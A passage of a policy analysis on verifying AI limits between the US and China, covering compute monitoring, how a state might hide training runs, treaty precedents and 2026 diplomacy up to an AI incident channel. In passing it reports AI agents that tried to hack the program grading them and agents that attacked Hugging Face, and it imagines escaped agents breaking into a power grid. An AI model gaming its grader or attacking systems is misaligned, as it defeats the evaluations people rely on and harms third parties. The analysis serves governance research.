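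The more a party would gain by cheating, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter it. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses the standard result from inspection theory that a rational party cheats if the chance of detection is lower than the gain from success divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must be 90%. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage will value the gain so highly that hardly any inspection system would be good enough, unless the penalty is enormous too.

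### The methods and how ready they are

Inspectors have to find all the chips and then check what people are doing with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. A cheat will look for the weakest point, so perfect monitoring of declared data centres is of little use if nobody can find the undeclared ones.

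| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips that never reach a declared site | Smuggled chips and those sold earlier | Feasible for new chips |
| Location checks | A registered chip that has moved | What the chip is doing | Partial, since many chips lack secure hardware |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared equipment and tampering | Sites unknown to the inspectors | Visits could start soon, but the instruments are immature |
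| Training records | False accounts of a declared run | Runs that nobody declared | Research stage |
| Embedded evaluators | Skipped tests and risky internal use of models | Work that staff hide from them | Beginning at Anthropic |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Secret sites and projects | Small, loyal teams | Available now, but of unknown reliability |

A registry is practical because so few companies can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. They would also need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips.

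Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. That would still leave about 300,000 missing.

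Several trusted computers can check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The test fails if someone has extracted the chip's secret key and answers from another machine.

Power use gives some indication of what a chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test in which a probe on a single Nvidia chip distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. When the researchers disguised training as ordinary use in four ways, an improved detector still caught at least 99% of it for three of the disguises. Detectors that rely on measurements of a whole data centre are easier to fool. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried five kinds of work that only resembled training,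 and their detectors misclassified all five as training. A state could run such decoys until inspectors stopped taking alarms seriously.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state that controls a data centre could also blur the difference between training a model and using it. That difference is already shrinking, because developers now do much of their training by having a model generate answers and rewarding the good ones.

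Training records provide a more direct check. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code used in between. An inspector picks some intervals at random, reruns them and compares the results with the saved copies. If the developer has falsified 1% of the intervals, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one. The inspector must then compare the declared work with the total the chips could have done. If the records account for 60% of a data centre's capacity but its power use implies 90%, a third of the work is missing from the records.

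Embedded evaluators can learn things that no meter records, such as whether managers overruled a safety team, but they depend on what the company shows them.

All the technical methods need more work, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking if governments want a deal before the tools are ready. Money is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, estimate that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that later equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

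### A hidden training run

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and one of them secretly starts a run of 10²⁷. Parshall calculates that the run would take two years on about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 homes. Five times as many chips could finish in five months but would draw 160 megawatts.

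A single site of either size would be hard to hide from satellites. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, mainly by its cooling equipment, but missed all four smaller ones. The cheat could put the chips inside a large factory, but only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to conceal them, few enough for inspectors to visit every one.

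The cheat could also split the training run across many small sites that exchange results over the internet. Parshall assumes that each site is hidden behind the electricity meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power as the site, and that inspectors visit such businesses at random.

| Chips per site | Power per site | Sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one site within two years |
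|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3.3 MW | 12 | 77 |
| 128 | 0.2 MW | 174 | 181 |
| 16 | 0.03 MW | 1,313 | 267 |

Smaller sites can hide among many more businesses, but a cheater needs so many of them that inspectors soon find one. Even if small sites could hide in much larger businesses, about 800 inspections a year would be enough, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency carries out.

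At the rates in the table, inspectors would have an even chance of finding a site within six months and a 78% chance within a year, so they would probably stop a two-year training run by its halfway point. If the run finished anyway, the model would have used ten times as much computation as the agreement allowed. At the recent pace of improvement in training methods, that is worth about 15 months of progress, which is less time than the run would take.

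Electricity companies have found loads this small before. Parshall estimates that cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at some 4,000 sites in the early 2010s, each using about as much as 16 AI chips. The local utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers had paid for, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

But the utility wanted to catch the thieves, whereas a government hiding its own project could falsify the readings, generate its own power or keep inspectors out of a military base. Parshall's figures are for the United States and assume that inspectors can trust grid data. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company, but American inspectors in China would have to rely much more on satellites, chip records and informants. The 20,000 chips are less than 2% of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes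 to China, so the registry would have to be extremely accurate to show they were missing.

Informants might do better. If 200 people knew about the project and each had a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 50 people, the chance would fall to 39%. These percentages hold only if people decide independently, and a state that threatens their families could make everyone less likely to talk.

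Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes this run. Today's methods could therefore give good warning of a cheating company, and probably of a state project with a million chips, but a determined state might complete the smaller run undetected.

### Limits that weaken every year

Because training methods keep improving, a fixed limit on training compute permits stronger models every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, legal under the agreement above, could in two years produce a model that would take 36 times as many operations (3.6 × 10²⁷) with today's methods.

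| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over two years | Operations needed in two years to match a 10²⁶ run today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (an assumption for a world that restricts AI research) | 2.25 times | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times (the estimate Scher and colleagues cite) | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave evidence that this is already a problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, he wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit only runs above 10²⁷, so most of those models used less than a tenth of the computation that these proposals would allow. He also wrote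 that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude were typically too high. Outsiders therefore need the developer's records to enforce a limit, and cannot rely on guesses based on a model's abilities.

Governments could lower the limit each year, but then they would have to find smaller sites. After a 36-fold gain, the hidden run described above would need about 550 chips and under one megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the cooling equipment for a site that size looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. If the cheat split the chips into groups of 16, inspectors would need nearly 10,000 visits a year instead of 267.

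Better methods for training across distant sites make verification even harder. A developer can keep each part of a run below the reporting limit by dividing it among several cloud companies, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. The paper warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

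Restricting research would make limits last longer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including ways to find covert projects and monitor high-risk organisations. But enforcing the restrictions would take the kind of surveillance that Carlsmith fears. Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Limiting it could work for a year or two, but governments would have to keep revising the limit.

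### What nuclear and chemical inspectors learned

The International Atomic Energy Agency faces an easier version of this problem, because plutonium does not become more powerful with time. Its inspectors assume a country needs about eight kilograms for a first bomb, and they aim to detect any diversion of ready-to-use material within about a month, before anyone could turn it into a weapon. AI inspectors could plan visits in the same way, but they would have to recalculate both the dangerous amount and the time available whenever training methods improved.

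The agency's worst failures have involved undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while they were regularly checking its declared material. The agency responded with rules that let inspectors visit more places, though only in countries that accept those rules.

Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria joined the convention in 2013, gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and still used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but none ever has, which suggests that governments may hesitate to use the strongest powers a treaty gives them.

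The 1963 test ban shows how negotiators can work around weak verification. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. An AI agreement could likewise begin with projects so large that satellites and spies would probably find them. It would leave out small training runs, just as the test ban left out underground tests, through which the arms race continued. The Pentagon's research agency ran Project Vela to develop ways of detecting Soviet tests, and IFP suggests that it start a similar programme for AI.

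An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Missiles had no commercial market, and neither superpower had to persuade private companies to stop making a profitable product.

### What would inspectors learn?

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of nuclear, chemical and biological agreements, describes a conflict between transparency and security. An inspector who can examine a training run may also learn how to copy it. Copying a finished model takes only its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so one careless or dishonest inspector could give away a billion-dollar project. A rival would also learn from inspections where the important data centres are and how to sabotage them.

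The United States has more to lose from leaked methods because it is ahead. China has more reason to worry about spying on its military, and about monitoring devices designed in America. Each side would also suspect that the other had hidden a back door in any device it supplied.

Chemical inspectors reduce the problem by letting a factory cover equipment that has nothing to do with the treaty. Several AI proposals apply the same idea to data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device on a data centre's cables that records its traffic in a form both sides could trust for later checks. The device would not find undeclared chips. IFP also discusses having an AI system examine the secret material, report only whether the developer has broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. Both governments would have to trust that system, which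 is difficult when they are negotiating because nobody can fully trust AI.

IFP proposes a contest in which teams run small data centres under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching other teams cheating. This would test verification better than designing it on paper, because each team would have a reason to find the flaws.

Researchers in China are interested in these methods too. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay by Dong published by Tsinghua University, calls for independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that each side can check. The researchers warn that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing.

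### Brakes without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the U.S. and Chinese governments need to agree only on which catastrophes they both want to avoid. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that they negotiate when to slow or stop AI development instead of how fast it should proceed. They would choose warning signs in advance and specify which work must slow or stop when those signs appear, before any model reaches a dangerous capability.

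Wagman's warning signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does itself, increasingly skilled attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards biological or cyber weapons, unusual increases in chip use, and practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and to leave the cheater worse off than keeping the agreement would.

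This approach weakens less over time than compute limits do, because it treats a dangerous ability as a warning sign however little computation produced it. It also asks less of each government than an immediate halt would. But of her five signs, only chip use is visible from outside a company, and even that is hard to measure at small sites. Inspectors would need access to internal research to see the other four, so her proposal depends on the verification methods that are least ready and most likely to expose secrets.

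The two governments would also have to set the exact levels at which the brakes would apply. Some of her signs have arguably appeared already, since OpenAI's agents tried in July to hack the program that graded them, and AI help has nearly doubled the speed at which Anthropic's models improve. If those events were enough to trigger the brakes, American companies would have to slow down first, so Washington would want higher levels than Beijing.

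Wagman also chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that shows how rules can work between countries that distrust each other. Its members, including the United States and China, assess one another's defences against money laundering and publicly list countries that fall short. Banks then deal more cautiously with those countries, which gives their governments a strong reason to improve.

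An AI pact would need a comparable penalty. The obvious candidate is losing access to advanced chips, but that would work as a penalty for China only if Washington had first relaxed some export controls. Washington could then restore them if inspectors found a violation.

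## What have governments done and agreed so far?

The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on frontier AI, so there is nothing yet for inspectors to check. Since 2023, governments have signed declarations, opened talks and asked companies for promises. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing also agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but neither promised to slow any developer down.

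### Agreement on the danger, 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It made the case for international coordination more clearly than most official texts have since. The signatories promised to study the risks together and keep meeting, but the declaration did not require them to test any model or hold one back.

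American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. Six months later in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as an American commission had recommended in 2021. This joint limit included no inspections and required little of either government, since neither had announced a plan to give that decision to a machine.

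President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests.

### The turn in 2025

Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed the order that made American dominance in AI national policy.

At a summit in Paris in February, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance told the summit that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", while the British government said the statement did too little to address national security. Signing would have committed the United States to almost nothing, so its refusal mattered mainly as a public rejection of the idea that countries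 should coordinate on AI.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, turned the contest framing into more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. Most concerned removing regulations, building data centres and exporting American AI. The plan also recommended that a government centre evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but it gave the centre no power to stop a release. It called for American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies where governments might negotiate joint rules.

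### Beijing in May, Washington in September

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), his government had recently imposed sanctions on Chinese companies, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

The two leaders discussed AI but signed nothing on it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the results of the visit as gains for American workers, farmers and industry. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and no change in the strategic competition. An article from Fudan University (2026) argued more hopefully that the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments.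 The Heritage and Fudan assessments could both be right, because the two governments can agree to talk about AI without competing less.

The talks became more specific on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiates with China on trade, met Vice Premier He Lifeng. They agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI and set up an emergency line for safety incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). Bessent said he wanted the two sides to agree on protocols for the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and non-state hackers.

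Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations. Putting AI under the trade talks usefully lets the same officials exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or minerals. But it could also turn safety into one more thing to bargain over, and trade negotiators are not experts in testing models.

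Xi then came to Washington for a summit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote on 25 September that it had ended without a formal AI agreement (*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The two governments published separate statements the next day. ABC News reported that they would create a channel for AI incidents, hold an AI dialogue in November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

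The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said that the two leaders had agreed to use that term (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, and neither government has used the dialogue to propose limits on superintelligence itself.

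A warning system for accidents and a November meeting were still more than the two countries had ever agreed on AI risk. Both were steps toward coordination, but Trump continued to treat AI as a contest. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

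### How Washington answered the call to slow down

American leaders had responded to Amodei's essay of 12 September by the time Xi arrived. Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, both treating AI as a contest. Johnson's view will probably matter less from January, because the Republicans lost control of Congress in November, but Trump could still veto a law requiring a slowdown.

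Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was to blame for the July attack on Hugging Face, and that laboratories must answer for their own conduct. In his view, they could slow their research whenever they liked.

Bessent is right that no law stops a company from slowing down alone, but a company that does so would lose ground to its competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together risk an antitrust suit. His answer suits a company that needs to take more care, but does little to help one that is already careful and fears its competitors won't be.

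### The White House accord

On 29 September, three days after the statements with China, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In an executive order the same day, Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in "What's In A Name?" (November 2026).

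The first deadlines followed in December. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

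Outside auditors could find problems that a company has missed or would rather ignore. They resemble the embedded evaluators in the first step of Amodei's plan, and the accord extends this kind of scrutiny to companies that had not volunteered for it. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and a voluntary accord has none of the licences, legal standards and penalties that restrain financial auditors.

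The commitments due in December under the accord do not require a company to stop training or using a model that an auditor judges dangerous. The voluntary early-access scheme of June 2026 does not require this either. Neither gives the government the power to block such a model, which Amodei asked for in November.

The accord partly fits both framings. It responds to fears about safety without delaying American companies much, so it does little to threaten the American lead. Neither the accord nor the talks with Beijing have placed any duties on Chinese companies.

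The European Union has gone further than the United States or China in imposing binding rules on AI developers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These rules apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but they do not limit how fast a company may develop its models.

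### Shenzhen and the November round

Bessent set out his expectations for the next talks in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the United States should have no illusions about its differences with China, and expected the two countries to keep competing.

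Chinese officials seemed to want more detail. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a report by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, drew on people involved in the negotiations. They wanted to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if it doesn't. The account also called for more countries to have a say. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told it that federal cooperation might be slow but that California could test arrangements first.

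Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks so that the technology always stays under human control. Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy. According to BigGo Finance, he later told NBC that they both favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not gone into what "minimum" meant.

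On the same day, Trump told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of his meeting with Xi described no specific safety mechanism.

It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place as a separate round. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mentioned such a session. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month, in a caption to *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article by the law professor Abiri (2026). If officials did meet, they have not published thresholds for alerts, a reporting deadline or a shared testing method. In Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech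 disputes linger* (2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested that progress was slow because both sides might prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust.

Bessent reported the most specific result after he returned. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that competition would not affect this agreement, and that American laboratories still had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

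If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement covers far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But Xinhua reported only Xi's general call for human control, and Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". A general who approves an attack is involved in it, even if drones then choose their own targets. On that reading, the agreement is compatible with the Pentagon's refusal in February to accept Anthropic's ban on weapons that kill without human control. A stricter reading, in which a person must approve each target, would force both militaries to change their plans, and each would find it almost impossible to check the other's compliance.

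Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with their joint declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

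### The United Nations

The United Nations has involved far more countries but asked even less of them. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. The two countries supported each other's resolutions, neither of which was binding.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and an annual meeting for governments to discuss how to govern it. The panel has no authority over companies, and its mandate excludes military uses. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the United States and one other country were the only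 ones to vote against appointing the panel's members.

Supporting safety talks at the United Nations has required little of China, since it has accepted no limits there. Still, the panel could help any later negotiation, because states that disagree about the evidence are unlikely to agree on when a model has become too dangerous.

### What would happen after an alert?

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what must happen after an alert.

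Governments have solved a similar problem before. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing for two days, until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and both the United States and China joined it.

| | Nuclear accident convention | US-China AI channel, as announced |
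|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert | A release of radioactive material that could cross a border and endanger people in another state | "Serious incidents", without a definition |
| Who receives it | Contact points that each state names and keeps available at all times | Not announced |
| How soon | "Forthwith" | Promptly, with no published deadline |
| What it contains | Time, place, cause and likely spread | Not announced |
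| What must follow | Prompt answers to other states' questions, as far as reasonable | Not announced |

The lack of a definition of a serious incident would have mattered in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company. If an incident is serious only when it harms the other country, Washington would have had no reason to warn Beijing. If any serious loss of control counts, Washington should have sent an alert, and Beijing would have learned something about how a leading American company's agents behave and where its security is weak. Under this broader definition, the United States might have to send most of the early alerts, because American companies build the most capable agents.

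The first people to notice an escaped agent will probably work for its developer or its victim, so the channel needs domestic rules that make companies report to their government quickly. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is reasonable for an investigation but too long for stopping software that can spread across the internet in hours. Companies may also be slower to report an incident if they expect their government to share the details with China.

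Suppose a swarm of American AI agents breaks into the Chinese electricity grid. The channel's most valuable use would be to tell Beijing that this was an accident, before Chinese commanders mistook it for an attack and retaliated. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. To be believable, the alert would have to include information that helped China stop the agents, such as the addresses they were using or a way to shut them down. The two governments could agree in advance on what to share, and test the procedure in a joint exercise.

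A channel between governments is also useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined. A channel staffed by technical experts might be less vulnerable to such political anger than a call between ministers, if the experts could act without waiting for permission.

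### A first step or a substitute for limits?

Kelly and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that works on crisis communications, argued that the two governments need regular talks before the first AI crisis. Officials who have met often can interpret an ambiguous message better than strangers can. Similarly, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press after the Washington summit that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability between the two countries more durable than the friendship of two leaders.

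Cold War history gives this view some support. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than two months later. But they had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958, so the hotline did not produce the treaty. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the superpowers agreed to set up in 1987 and which Croucher (2026) mentions in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, are a more useful example. The centres later carried the notifications that arms treaties required. An AI channel could likewise begin with accidents and later carry notices of large training runs, the next stage in the gradual route that Scher and colleagues proposed.

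The case against relying on the channel is that it works only after something has gone wrong. An alert might help the other country contain an escaped agent, but it could come too late if a superintelligence had escaped. Abiri therefore proposes that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods comes close to this, but a government can share its methods without requiring any company to use them.

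The channel may also be convenient for some politicians, since a president asked why he has not limited AI can answer that he is already working with China on safety. But there is no sign so far that the channel has displaced a stronger agreement. Trump had rejected a slowdown before the Washington summit, and Beijing had not offered one. Without the channel, the two governments would most likely have had no AI agreement in September.

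The channel also does not show that Washington has moved towards treating AI as a matter for coordination rather than a contest. Even a government that wants only to win has reason to prevent an accidental war, which is why Bessent could defend both the talks and the American lead in the same interview. A rule that was inconvenient for the side that had to follow it would be stronger evidence. Chinese negotiators have asked what should happen when a government fails to report an incident, and that question could lead to such a rule. If the two sides agreed on an answer, each would have accepted a duty to report AI incidents to the other, with a consequence for failing to do so.
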